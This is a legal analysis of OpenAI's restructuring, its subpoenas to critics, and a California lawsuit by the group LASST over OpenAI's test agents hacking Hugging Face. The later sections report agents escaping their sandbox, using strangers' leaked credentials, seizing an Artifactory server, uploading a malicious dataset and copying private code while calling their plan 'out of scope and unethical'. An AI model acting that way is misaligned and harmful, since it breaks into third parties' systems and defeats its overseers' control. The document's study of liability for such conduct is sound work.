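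This would limit the attorneys general as well. They could make the nonprofit's directors use their powers properly, but they could not enforce powers the nonprofit no longer had. If the PBC's own directors neglected the mission, only shareholders could sue. According to the coalition, no shareholder had done so in any reported case since Delaware created PBCs more than a decade earlier.

The coalition therefore asked for less than it had in April. It could accept a PBC if the company's certificate of incorporation put the mission above every other interest. OpenAI would also have to give the nonprofit at least the powers it already had, or set up an equally strong and independent enforcement system.

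LASST reviewed xAI's corporate filings and reported that xAI was no longer a PBC, although the company had told the public and at least one court that it was. OpenAI's lawyers had also described xAI as a PBC in May 2025. The finding gave LASST another reason to distrust the PBC form, because the status does little to guarantee safety if a company can give it up with so little notice.

### OpenAI's case for restructuring

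OpenAI set out its position in a letter to Bonta on 15 May. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) answers the other coalition's petition but addresses many of the same objections.

OpenAI's main argument was that it had to restructure to raise enough money. GPT-3, released in 2020, had needed more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 two years earlier. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google $75 billion. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had turned the company down because it could not offer ordinary shares, and that those who did invest had done so on the condition that it change its structure soon. OpenAI argued that if it fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would decide how AGI turned out.

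This is a serious answer to the critics, because full control of a company that can no longer compete would not give the nonprofit much influence over AGI. But the argument supports ordinary shares much better than it supports weaker nonprofit control. Not for Private Gain had asked why OpenAI could not simplify its investors' rights while leaving the nonprofit in charge, and OpenAI's revised plan suggests that it could at least partly do so.

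OpenAI also denied misusing charitable assets. Its lawyers argued that those assets were mainly the nonprofit's stake in the subsidiary, which it still held. The nonprofit had transferred property to the subsidiary in 2019, but it received a stake of fair value in return, according to an independent valuation. They also pointed out that other charities own businesses. The Mozilla Foundation, for example, controls the company behind the Firefox browser.

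They promised that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors, that it could remove them at any time and for any reason, and that it would have a say over major decisions such as a sale. They denied that OpenAI intended to eliminate the nonprofit's control. Their denial was accurate for the May plan, but the petition dated from April, when OpenAI's published plan was for the PBC to run and control the business. In the letter, they also acknowledged that the PBC's directors would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, which confirmed one of the critics' central points.

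### The subpoenas

While Bonta and Jennings were considering the revised plan, OpenAI used the Musk case to demand documents from its critics. A party to an American lawsuit can subpoena outsiders who may have relevant evidence. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) lists LASST among at least seven nonprofits that received subpoenas.

Tyler Johnston is the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. On the evening of 19 August 2025, his roommate messaged him that a man was at the door with legal documents. Calvin, Encode's general counsel, has said that a sheriff's deputy arrived as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

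Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the demands to Encode and to Johnston. The demands to LASST may have been different, but these are the best guide to what OpenAI was seeking. The blogger thezvi reproduced the nine requests to Encode in *OpenAI #15*. Six were about Musk, Meta and their associates, or attempts to buy OpenAI. They covered, for instance, donations from Musk and any part he had played in founding Encode.

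The other three were much broader. OpenAI asked Encode to identify all its funders, with the date and amount of each contribution. It also asked for every document about OpenAI's governance and possible changes to it, and about SB 53, a California bill that would impose transparency rules on large AI companies and protect their whistleblowers. The demand to Johnston did not mention SB 53 but covered funding and the restructuring. Johnston said that complying would have meant handing over a list of practically every journalist, congressional office and former employee The Midas Project had talked to about the subject.

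OpenAI called the subpoenas routine. Kwon said that Encode had joined the Musk case by filing its brief, and that it was fair to ask who was funding Encode and whether it was working with a competitor. He gave a similar reason for subpoenaing The Midas Project, which he said had campaigned in support of Musk's position. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, and said that lawyers usually start by asking for "all" documents and then negotiate. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he also described delivery by a sheriff as standard procedure. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the aim was to find out whether the groups' backers owned stakes in OpenAI's competitors.

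The recipients thought OpenAI was trying to intimidate them. Calvin said Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it. He conceded that OpenAI might have been able to claim good faith if it had asked only about Encode's funders and its contacts with Musk. Encode refused to hand over its private communications. Calvin said OpenAI never replied to Encode's objection, while Kwon said only that the two sides' lawyers had dealt with each other politely. Calvin also said a magistrate judge had criticised OpenAI's broader conduct in gathering evidence for the Musk case. Johnston said The Midas Project had played no part in that case.

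OpenAI had some reason to question Encode, which had chosen to file a brief, and perhaps LASST, which by its own account had helped write it. But a search for Musk's money does not explain why OpenAI needed everything Encode had on SB 53, a state bill. thezvi similarly accepted the request about Musk's donations but called the one about SB 53 indefensible. The evidence does not show whether OpenAI's executives meant to frighten their critics. Either way, the demands were a heavy burden for such small groups, as Encode had only three full-time staff.

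### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after Bonta and Jennings agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions. In Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Hedley, Whitmer, Dong and Calvin concluded that the new structure still went against OpenAI's mission but was much better than the December 2024 plan. The table compares the coalition's requests from April and May with the final terms.

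| Issue | What the coalition asked for | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Mission and profit | The mission comes first in every decision | The mission comes first in safety and security decisions only |
| Nonprofit control | Powers at least as strong as before, or another strong system of enforcement | The nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors, can remove them, and has a veto over safety and security decisions |
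| Who can enforce the mission | At least the attorneys general, directors and parties with a special interest | The attorneys general oversee the nonprofit's use of its powers and the 20 concessions |
| Independent directors | A majority with no direct or indirect personal interest in the business | A majority, but the PBC's board decides who counts as independent |
| Profits above the caps | They continue to benefit humanity | No caps; the nonprofit gets 26 per cent of the PBC and a right to more shares |
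| Control of AGI | The nonprofit, or a similar body | No special right for the nonprofit |
| Promise to stop and assist a safer rival | OpenAI keeps it | The PBC adopts it with the rest of the Charter, but not in its certificate of incorporation |

The critics made their most important gains on safety. On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions or stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Its responsibilities include the development of models as well as their release, so they seem to cover internal tests like those that led to the Hugging Face hack. However, the terms do not define all of the committee's powers, and an earlier document that apparently does is not public.

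The nonprofit had less control over the PBC than it appeared to. All but one of its directors also sat on the PBC's board, so they would be supervising themselves, and the terms required only one more separate director within a year. The nonprofit can dismiss PBC directors at will, as OpenAI's lawyers had promised in May, but the final terms also let other shareholders do so. By a two-thirds vote, they can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months. The coalition worried that shareholders would use this power against directors they thought took the mission too seriously.

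The financial result is harder to judge. The nonprofit's 26 per cent stake was worth about $130 billion, compared with the roughly $30 billion that the press had reported in January 2025. Under the old structure it had reportedly owned only about 2 per cent, but it was entitled to all profits above the caps, which could have been worth far more if OpenAI succeeded. In exchange for those profits, it received the right to an undisclosed number of extra shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition pointed out that this gives the nonprofit a financial reason to favour speed, although its job is to tell the company when to slow down.

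Bonta and Jennings gained more regular oversight than before, but over a narrower range of decisions. OpenAI's senior executives must meet with their offices at least every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must do so twice a year. OpenAI must also give them 21 days' notice before any transaction that would reduce the nonprofit's rights. The coalition urged Bonta and Jennings not to rely on OpenAI's word and named five things to watch over the following year, including whether the safety committee had full-time staff and whether the nonprofit appointed a chief executive independent of the business.

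LASST could monitor this but had no evident way to enforce it. In April 2025 the coalition had asked for the mission to be enforceable by parties with a special interest, which might have given some outside groups a right to sue. According to the coalition, the final terms left enforcement to the two attorneys general. When LASST sued over the Hugging Face hack, it named both organisations produced by the restructuring as defendants but relied on other laws.

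## Why a group that was not hacked could sue

Hugging Face had the most obvious claim against OpenAI because the agents broke into its servers, and California's computer crime law lets the owner of a hacked computer sue. LASST owned none of the computers involved, so its right to sue depends on dozens of hours of staff time and on a 2023 ruling in a dispute between a doctors' association and a health insurer.

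### Responses before the lawsuit

OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents were behind the intrusion. When LASST filed its complaint ten weeks later, Hugging Face had not sued. The two companies seemed to be on good terms in public, and Hugging Face's chief executive had supplied a statement for OpenAI's July notice. In early September, Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face. OpenAI relies heavily on Nvidia's chips, so the pending sale gave Hugging Face a reason to avoid suing one of its buyer's important customers, though that does not prove this was why it had not sued. Hugging Face could still sue, because the computer crime law generally gives victims three years to do so.

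Fifteen state attorneys general took a harder line, writing to OpenAI to demand that it keep all documents, data and communications that might be relevant to the incident, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They also wanted OpenAI to protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, and to stop the testing that had led to the breach until it could show that it could test safely. They believed OpenAI might have broken state and federal laws, including the consumer protection and data privacy statutes they enforce.

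Lawyers often send a demand to keep evidence before they investigate or sue. The demand makes missing records harder to explain later, but only a court could force OpenAI to stop testing. The Pennsylvania office also misleadingly describes OpenAI as having "released" the experimental model, which OpenAI was still testing internally when the agents got out. The signatories included Texas, Florida and Alabama, but not California or Delaware, the two states that had negotiated the terms of OpenAI's restructuring.

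LASST wanted a court to say who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm. Whitmer told Lotz that there should be "legal mechanisms that tie these harms back to a responsible human" or company. Neither a letter from attorneys general nor a private settlement between OpenAI and Hugging Face would establish who is responsible. A win in San Francisco Superior Court would only partly do so, because California trial court decisions do not bind other courts. The case would have to reach an appeal court to create a binding precedent.

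### How LASST gets from one law to another

CDAFA, the computer crime law, is part of California's Penal Code, so public prosecutors can enforce it. Section 502(e) also allows private lawsuits, but only by an owner or lessee of the computer, network, program or data who has suffered damage or loss. Such a plaintiff can ask for compensation as well as an injunction. Hugging Face easily fits this description, and some of the users whose credentials the agents exploited might fit it too if they could show a loss, but LASST does not.

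LASST therefore sued under the UCL. The statute's ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff sue under the UCL over a breach of another law, and a practice can also be unfair even if no other law forbids it. The California Supreme Court explained both rules in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc.* (Evans, 2023), the decision that LASST also needs for its standing. LASST makes both kinds of claim, and its "unlawful" claim alleges a breach of CDAFA.

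California courts have allowed this kind of borrowing even when the plaintiff could not have sued under the other law. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores*, a 1998 case, a campaigning company accused a supermarket chain of selling cigarettes to children. The Penal Code made this a crime but did not give private parties a right to sue over it. The California Supreme Court let the case go ahead under the UCL.

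California precedent is against one objection OpenAI could raise, which is that LASST should not be able to cite a different statute to get around the legislature's choice of who may sue over a computer break-in. In *Cel-Tech*, a 1999 case about mobile phone sales, the California Supreme Court held that another law blocks a UCL claim only if it actually bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. CDAFA gives owners and lessees a claim, but that neither bars a UCL claim nor permits the conduct. Its civil section begins by stating that the CDAFA claim is in addition to any other civil remedy.

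The UCL offers a private plaintiff less than CDAFA would. As Evans notes, the UCL allows injunctions and restitution (the return of money or property the defendant took), but not damages. Only certain public officials can ask for civil penalties. LASST gave OpenAI no money that a court could order returned, so LASST can mainly hope for an injunction. The UCL does not provide for legal fees either, so LASST would have to seek them under a separate California law that lets courts award fees to people who enforce important public rights.

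### What Proposition 64 changed

Before 2004, LASST would not have needed to show any injury, because anyone could bring a UCL case on behalf of the general public. Critics complained that lawyers used this rule to file frivolous lawsuits against small businesses without a client or evidence that anyone had been harmed.

In November 2004 California's voters approved Proposition 64, which ended this. A private plaintiff must now have "suffered injury in fact" and have "lost money or property as a result of" the practice it is suing over. An injury in fact is real and specific to the plaintiff. Federal courts accept some injuries that are not financial, such as certain invasions of privacy, but the UCL requires an economic injury. Public officials who enforce the UCL do not have to meet this test.

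The required loss can be very small. In *Kwikset* (2011), customers had bought locks allegedly mislabeled as American-made. The locks worked, but the California Supreme Court held that the customers had lost money because they would not otherwise have bought them, or not at that price. The court required only an "identifiable trifle" of economic injury, a phrase Evans repeated in 2023.

Proposition 64 also left out the two parts of the federal standing test that defeated Gerstein Harrow's PoolTogether case. It replaced the federal causation rule with the words "as a result of", and it did not require that a ruling be likely to remedy the injury. The second omission helps LASST a great deal, because no injunction against OpenAI could restore the hours LASST's staff lost.

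A plaintiff that has lost something of its own can ask for an injunction that mainly benefits other people. The order LASST wants would mainly protect companies and public bodies whose computers OpenAI's agents might enter in future.

### The Aetna decision

LASST relies on a case that the California Medical Association (CMA), which has more than 37,000 members, brought against the health insurer Aetna. Aetna pays more of the bill when patients use doctors and clinics in its network. In 2009 it adopted a policy to get its network doctors to refer fewer patients outside the network, and it could take action against doctors who ignored a warning. Aetna said it adopted the policy partly because some doctors were sending patients to facilities in which they had a financial interest. The CMA thought the policy interfered with doctors' medical judgment. It learned of the policy in 2010 and sued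 in July 2012.

CMA had a standing problem much like LASST's. Aetna's policy applied to individual doctors, and after Proposition 64 an association cannot sue under the UCL based on its members' losses, so CMA had to show a loss of its own. Its general counsel estimated that its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the policy. They investigated it, wrote a three-page guide for doctors, dealt with Aetna on behalf of doctors it had threatened, and asked two state departments to step in. At least some of this time would otherwise have gone into other work for members, an injury lawyers call a diversion of resources.

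Two lower courts ruled against CMA. The California Supreme Court reversed them in July 2023, with all seven justices agreeing.

The court first had to decide whether staff time counts as money or property when the organisation would have paid the same salaries anyway. Evans reasoned that staff time is limited, so an organisation that starts a new project must take hours from another project or hire more people. CMA paid the same salaries as before but got less of the work it wanted in return.

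The harder question was whether Aetna had caused the loss. Aetna argued that CMA had lost the hours by its own choice, since nobody had made it oppose the policy. Evans accepted that the response was voluntary but thought Aetna should have foreseen it, because doctors under threat were likely to complain to the most prominent doctors' association in the state, and the association was likely to help them.

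The court set limits to stop organisations from creating an injury just to sue. The organisation needs a genuine mission that existed before the dispute, and it must have spent resources responding to a practice it saw as a threat to that mission. Time spent preparing or pursuing the UCL lawsuit does not count.

An earlier case, *Two Jinn*, shows how the last limit works. A bail agency had paid to investigate a company that it accused of providing bail services without a licence, and it claimed the cost as its injury. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because the agency had spent the money to collect evidence for its lawsuit.

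Aetna and the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, did not think these limits would be enough. The Chamber imagined a lawyer who wants to sue travel agencies for leaving their agents' licences off their websites. The lawyer sets up a group for transparency in travel and hires one person. After a few weeks the group "diverts" that person to writing letters to travel agencies, and then it sues. Evans thought such a group would struggle to prove that it had a sincere mission apart from the planned lawsuit. This is a fair answer to the example, but much depends on the facts of each case, and a plaintiff can get quite far before anybody examines them.

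Ball, Billeci and Vogt, lawyers at the large commercial firm Goodwin Procter, wrote in *Batten down the hatches* that the ruling "sets the stage for a seismic shift" in UCL litigation. But the court held only that CMA had enough evidence to go to trial on whether it met the test.

### How LASST's hours compare

LASST's complaint seems to follow the Aetna ruling closely. According to Sunil (2026), in *OpenAI sued over AI agents’ alleged hack of Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that the hack pulled staff away from their usual work to explain what had happened, the legal questions it raised and the possible dangers. The table compares this claim, along with the "dozens of hours" that Bot Mutiny quotes, with CMA's.

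| | CMA's claim against Aetna | LASST's claim against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 200 to 250 hours | "Dozens of hours" |
| What staff did | Investigated the policy, advised doctors, dealt with Aetna, wrote to two state departments | Informed regulators, civil society and the public, including through three briefings |
| The organisation's mission | Promoting medicine and public health, since 1856 | Making science and technology safer by legal means, since 2024 |
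| Who bore the direct harm | Its own members | Hugging Face, which LASST does not represent |
| Time between learning of the conduct and suing | About two years | Ten weeks |

The smaller number of hours should not matter much, because an identifiable trifle is enough and dozens of hours is a noticeable amount of work for a small team. CMA did not have precise records either. One of its employees testified that it was still working out the cost of its response, and the court accepted the general counsel's later estimate as evidence.

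LASST's mission should also meet the test for standing. When OpenAI disclosed the hack, LASST had existed for about two years and had already filed briefs on pathogen research, set up a fund for AI whistleblowers and opposed OpenAI's restructuring. None of this work looks like preparation for a UCL case about hacking. OpenAI would also find it awkward to claim that it could not have foreseen a reaction from LASST, which it had subpoenaed the year before.

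The timing is a bigger problem. CMA worked on Aetna's policy for about two years before it went to court, so it was easy to believe that some of that work was unrelated to a lawsuit. LASST filed ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and less than five weeks after the two detailed reports. Its complaint relies heavily on those reports, so someone at LASST presumably had to study them for the lawsuit. Anyone preparing a briefing in September would have had to study them too. OpenAI can argue that this was the same work, done in order to sue.

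But in CMA's case it was enough that "some or all" of the diverted time was independent of the lawsuit, so LASST does not need to show this for every hour. If LASST held even one of its three briefings for reasons unrelated to the case, and put off other work to do it, that could be enough. When LASST held the briefings and when it began to plan the lawsuit may therefore matter more than the total number of hours.

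These details will matter less at the start of the case. OpenAI's first chance to attack LASST's standing would normally be a demurrer, a request to dismiss a claim because the alleged facts would not support it even if true. The judge would have to assume that LASST diverted the hours as it says. Later, OpenAI could demand documents and question LASST's staff under oath about how they spent their time. Some of LASST's internal discussions would be confidential because they involve legal advice, but LASST would still have to produce evidence of its injury.

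### Is this just LASST's ordinary work?

OpenAI could also argue that LASST lost nothing because explaining the dangers of AI is already part of its work, which LASST describes as a mixture of court cases and public advocacy. LASST's supporters would expect it to speak up when hundreds of AI agents break into another company. On this view, the hack gave LASST's staff an occasion to do their usual work, as an election does for political reporters.

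CMA faced almost the same argument. The Court of Appeal ruled against CMA partly because the time its staff had spent on Aetna's policy was "typical of the support CMA provides its members". The California Supreme Court rejected this reasoning, saying that the lower court had confused the doctors' injuries with CMA's own, and that a threat to an organisation's mission can injure the organisation even if it responds in its usual way.

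The Aetna test requires the spending to serve the organisation's existing mission. If such spending could never count as an injury, no organisation could pass. LASST would fail because it was doing its usual work, and a group that had never dealt with AI would fail because the hack did not threaten its mission.

The reply works only if LASST gave something up. LASST would help its case by naming the projects it delayed and estimating how many hours each one lost. If its staff spent September on AI briefings they would have held anyway, and only made the hack the topic, LASST would have a hard time showing that it lost anything.

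There is a related objection that seems more dangerous to me-too claims of this kind, and it concerns the threat to LASST's mission.

LASST has copied the pattern of CMA's case. Aetna's policy interfered with CMA's work helping doctors to practise as they thought best, but it is less clear what the hack interfered with at LASST. The hack may even have helped LASST by giving people a reason to listen to a group that had been warning about AI.

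A federal appeals court once held that an organisation cannot base its standing on harm to "pure issue-advocacy", meaning efforts to change policy. The same court later doubted that advocacy can be separated so easily from other activities. Evans discussed both decisions but did not choose between them, because CMA served its members as well as lobbied. LASST has no affected members, so OpenAI could ask the court to settle the question.

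LASST's best precedent here may be a 2015 case about foie gras. The Animal Legal Defense Fund, like LASST an advocacy group acting on its principles, had campaigned for California's ban on selling foie gras and then discovered that a Napa restaurant was still serving it. The fund took staff off other projects to investigate the restaurant, and they spent months trying to persuade local authorities to enforce the ban. The Court of Appeal accepted this as an economic injury, and Evans cited the decision with approval.

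The fund, however, was trying to stop one restaurant from breaking one law. LASST has to show that its briefings were also meant to counteract what OpenAI was doing, not just to comment on the news. A briefing that urged regulators to act against OpenAI would fit the precedent well, more so than a general talk on the lessons of the hack. LASST seems likely to survive an early challenge to its standing, but the result is harder to predict once OpenAI can examine what was in the briefings.

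### Why the choice of court matters

LASST would have a much weaker case in federal court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, decided in June 2024, doctors and medical associations that oppose abortion challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decisions to relax its rules on the abortion drug mifepristone. The associations said they had spent considerable time and money on studies, petitions and public education, at the expense of their other priorities. The US Supreme Court unanimously held that this did not give them standing. It wrote that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and advocating against what the defendant has done.

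That description comes uncomfortably close to LASST's three briefings. The Supreme Court left its 1982 decision in *Havens Realty* in place but read it narrowly. In that case, a landlord lied about which flats were available, which directly interfered with a counselling service that one plaintiff, a fair housing group, ran for people looking for homes. OpenAI's agents did not interfere with any LASST service in that way.

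California's courts do not have to follow the federal rule, because Article III of the US Constitution does not bind them. In a UCL case, standing depends on the words that Proposition 64 added to the statute, and the California Supreme Court has final authority over their meaning. A judge in San Francisco must apply that court's Aetna ruling unless the court overrules it.

OpenAI could still argue that if the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision narrowed *Havens Realty*, California should narrow the UCL to match. Proposition 64's stated aim was to adopt the injury requirement of the US Constitution, and the Aetna court drew on a long line of federal cases that followed *Havens Realty*.

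This argument is serious but has weaknesses. Evans treated the federal cases as persuasive rather than binding, and also relied on California decisions such as *Kwikset*. The objection that organisations can gain standing by spending resources is partly about causation, and Proposition 64 has its own rule on that. In any case, OpenAI would probably have to take the argument to the California Supreme Court.

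OpenAI could not easily avoid the suit by moving it to federal court. A defendant can make that move, called removal, if a federal court could have heard the case originally. One possible ground is that the case involves federal law, but LASST relies on California statutes. Another is that the two sides are from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. A defendant generally cannot use that ground in its home state, and OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco.

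If OpenAI moved the case to federal court, it would have to argue that its opponent, LASST, has standing, because the party that wants a case in federal court must show that the court has the power to hear it. If the federal judge disagreed, the judge would usually send the case back to state court in San Francisco, where LASST could continue under the Aetna rule.

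## The claim that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law

LASST's "unlawful" claim fails unless OpenAI broke CDAFA, the computer crime law. OpenAI accepts that its agents broke into Hugging Face. LASST will find it harder to prove that OpenAI did it "knowingly", as every offence LASST has cited requires.

### The three offences

Justia's *CA Penal Code § 502* (2024) lists all fourteen offences under CDAFA. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST accuses OpenAI of three of them and needs to prove only one.

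| Offence | Main supporting facts | Fit, leaving knowledge aside |
|---|---|---|
| Accessing a computer without permission, or causing access to it | Agents used leaked credentials to request private datasets and later ran commands on Hugging Face's servers | Very good |
| Accessing a computer and taking, copying or using its data without permission | Agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's live systems and copied four private code repositories | Good |
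| Introducing a "computer contaminant" | Agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made the servers disclose confidential information | Arguable |

The access offence suits LASST best. CDAFA defines access broadly, to include communicating with a computer or giving it instructions. The agents were free to read whatever Hugging Face publishes on its public website, but they had no permission to use strangers' credentials or run commands on its servers. The offence also covers anyone who causes access to a computer, so LASST does not have to show that a person at OpenAI typed the commands.

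Under another provision, someone who causes access "by any means" from one jurisdiction to a computer in another counts as having personally accessed it in both. The provision is probably meant mainly to settle where a case can be brought, and LASST should not have to prove that Hugging Face's servers are in California. But it also makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that only the agents accessed the servers.

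The data offence fits slightly less well, even though the agents clearly took data. It applies to a person who accesses a computer and takes data from it, but does not mention causing something else to take the data. A court may think this distinction too fine, since people who steal data nearly always use software to do it.

The contaminant claim is the weakest of the three. A contaminant is a set of computer instructions designed to modify, damage, record or transmit information in a computer without the owner's permission. The definition includes viruses and worms but is not limited to them. According to OpenAI, the first malicious dataset caused Hugging Face's servers to disclose confidential information without running any operating-system commands. OpenAI could therefore argue that the dataset was data rather than instructions. The code that agents later ran on the servers fits the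 definition better.

Under the computer crime law, a first access offence that does no damage is an infraction with a fine of up to $1,000, while taking data can be a felony with up to three years in prison. This difference should not matter to LASST, because the UCL does not distinguish between minor and serious breaches.

OpenAI might also cite an exemption for people acting within the scope of their employment, which covers acts reasonably necessary to a work assignment. Running ExploitGym was presumably an employee's assignment, but breaking into Hugging Face was not necessary to it, so the exemption seems unlikely to help.

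### What "knowingly" requires

Under California's Penal Code, a person acts "knowingly" if they know the facts that make the act an offence, even if they don't know that it is illegal. According to FindLaw's guide to the state's computer crimes, a prosecutor must prove knowledge for each crime, which may be difficult if the defendant acted by accident. Because LASST is bringing a civil case, it only has to show that OpenAI more likely than not had the necessary knowledge, rather than prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

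The wording of the access offence could also help LASST. It applies to "any computer", so OpenAI's staff may not need to have known that the agents would target Hugging Face in particular. It is unclear whether a defendant must know that it lacks permission, or only that it is accessing the computer. On the reading most favourable to LASST, it would be enough that someone at OpenAI knew the agents were getting into outside computers, if the owners had not in fact agreed.

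Even on that reading, the claim requires that someone knew about access to a computer that did not belong to OpenAI. Lotz quotes LASST's allegation that employees or officers had "actual knowledge" or were wilfully blind. LASST also alleges that the agents acted knowingly, which might make the staff's knowledge unnecessary. These arguments need different evidence, and none is easy to prove.

### What OpenAI's staff knew

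OpenAI has admitted to serious warning signs, but most of them do not show that its agents accessed other people's computers without permission. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using the message board, along with "instances of disallowed internet access". OpenAI had forbidden that access, but the owners of the websites had not necessarily done so, and an agent does not violate CDAFA by leaving its sandbox to read a public web page.

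The same problem affects the evidence from June and early July. The responders learned that agents had misused Artifactory, and eventually that the agents had taken control of it. But OpenAI ran that copy of Artifactory on its own systems, and a company does not commit a computer crime when its software takes over a server the company owns.

Two other episodes in OpenAI's report could be more useful to LASST. On 13 May, during a training run, an agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a file. On 26 May, agents found six more credentials and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face, where one agent set up an application to relay web traffic. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the activity on 26 May was connected to the intrusion Hugging Face disclosed in July. Still, its agents were already using other people's Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks earlier.

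The report does not establish that any human noticed this at the time. OpenAI may have found it only when it reviewed its records. But the team that spotted the forbidden internet access did so at about the same time as the second episode. If the team saw agents using other people's Hugging Face accounts, LASST could argue that OpenAI knew about unauthorised access to another company's computers and carried on. The team's messages from that week may be the most important evidence LASST could obtain.

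LASST also cites a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language. Constantin lists it among the incidents that came to light after July. The attack raises the same question of whether anyone at OpenAI knew about it before the company restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

That restart is probably the best fact LASST already has. OpenAI had found an administrator-level break-in two days earlier, and its responders had linked suspicious activity in June to an ExploitGym test. The staff who allowed the tests to resume must have known there was some risk. But they had also removed a shared credential, blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and limited the requests that agents could make. If they believed these fixes would work, they did not know that the agents would get out again. They may have been careless, but CDAFA requires more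 than carelessness. LASST would have a much stronger case if it found that someone had warned that the fixes were inadequate.

OpenAI's behaviour after the break-in suggests that it did not know it was responsible. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's own data, which would be strange if it knew that the intruder was its own test. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise it was responsible until nearly a week after the breach, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. This lack of awareness helps OpenAI under CDAFA, though it is embarrassing as a matter of safety.

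LASST could try to combine what different employees knew. One team had seen the message board and the internet access in May, other staff had investigated in June, and by OpenAI's account the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the message board in early July. In *United States v. Bank of New England*, a 1987 case about a bank that failed to report large cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together the knowledge of several employees. A California court does not have to follow that decision. Even if it did, the combined knowledge would show that OpenAI knew its agents could escape and cooperate, but not that it knew they were breaking into other companies, unless the May evidence shows that too.

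### Wilful blindness

Courts sometimes treat people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided finding it out. The leading case is *Global-Tech v. SEB*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2011. A manufacturer copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents, without telling the lawyer about the copying. The Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if it believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough. The case concerned federal patent law, so it does not settle what CDAFA requires, but OpenAI would cite it.

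The manufacturer deliberately kept its lawyer uninformed, and it is harder to find anything similar in OpenAI's conduct. According to Lotz, LASST emphasises that OpenAI switched off the agents' cyber safeguards and gave them tasks they could not solve as intended. The models also ran without the automatic review that OpenAI uses on its commercial products, so OpenAI had in effect turned off systems that could have warned it. OpenAI concedes in its report that its production guardrails would have detected the hack as unsafe.

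OpenAI removed the guardrails to measure what the models could do without them. Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* describes this as standard industry practice for these tests and compares it to taking the brakes off a car for a crash test. OpenAI could have kept separate monitoring in place while the filters were off, and it now plans to monitor its models' written reasoning more closely. Failing to do this earlier was arguably reckless, but it does not show that anyone wanted to remain ignorant.

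The decision in June to let the test continue is more suspicious, because the on-call staff had received an alert and could have looked further. But they had investigated and identified the test behind the activity, and in July their colleagues took Artifactory offline and told its maker about the flaw. People trying to avoid the truth do not usually do these things. LASST probably needs an internal message showing that someone suspected the agents were attacking outsiders and chose not to check.

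Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) is more encouraging for LASST. The law firm considers a security agent that is meant to work in a defined environment but breaks into a third party's systems. It thinks criminal intent would be difficult to prove if nobody could reasonably have anticipated the break-in, assuming the agent or model had caused no similar incidents before. Evidence that the operator had ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or failed to respond to repeated signs of trouble could change the result. Four weeks after Alston & Bird published this on 30 July, OpenAI admitted to earlier escapes and to warning signs that had not led it to stop the tests for good.

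### An employee, a faulty program and an agent

LASST's remaining argument is that the agents knew what they were doing and that OpenAI is responsible for what they knew. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST cites the METR investigation, where agents reasoned that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical", and an OpenAI blog post, where an agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". If the agents' knowledge counts as OpenAI's, LASST can win without proving what the company's staff knew.

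The difficulty is clearer if a human commits the same break-in. Suppose OpenAI gives the ExploitGym tasks to an employee and allows the employee to exploit only one flaw in each target. The employee finds some Hugging Face credentials online, uses them to break in, and looks for clues about how OpenAI will mark the work. The employee has plainly acted knowingly. California employers are generally liable for wrongs that grow out of an employee's work, even if the employee disobeyed instructions, so Hugging Face would have a good claim against OpenAI even though no manager knew about the break-in.

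Even in this case, LASST might have a little more trouble than Hugging Face. In *Emery v. Visa* (2002), a California appeals court held that UCL liability depends on the defendant's own participation in the practice, not just its responsibility for someone else's conduct. But a company can participate only through the people who work for it, so OpenAI could not easily use this rule to avoid liability for its employee's actions.

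Suppose OpenAI uses an ordinary program to download public test data. Because of a programming mistake, the program tries any credentials it finds and copies private files. Nobody at OpenAI knows this, and the program does not know anything in a sense a court would recognise. OpenAI may have been negligent, but it has not broken CDAFA. It would break the law if an engineer noticed and left the program running.

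An AI agent behaves much more like the employee, because it can recognise that a method is off limits and use it anyway, but its legal status is closer to the program's. California's Civil Code provides that any "person" may be an agent, in the legal sense of someone who represents another, and software is not a person. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. An instrument's acts may count as its owner's, but there is no established rule that an instrument has knowledge that could also count as its owner's.

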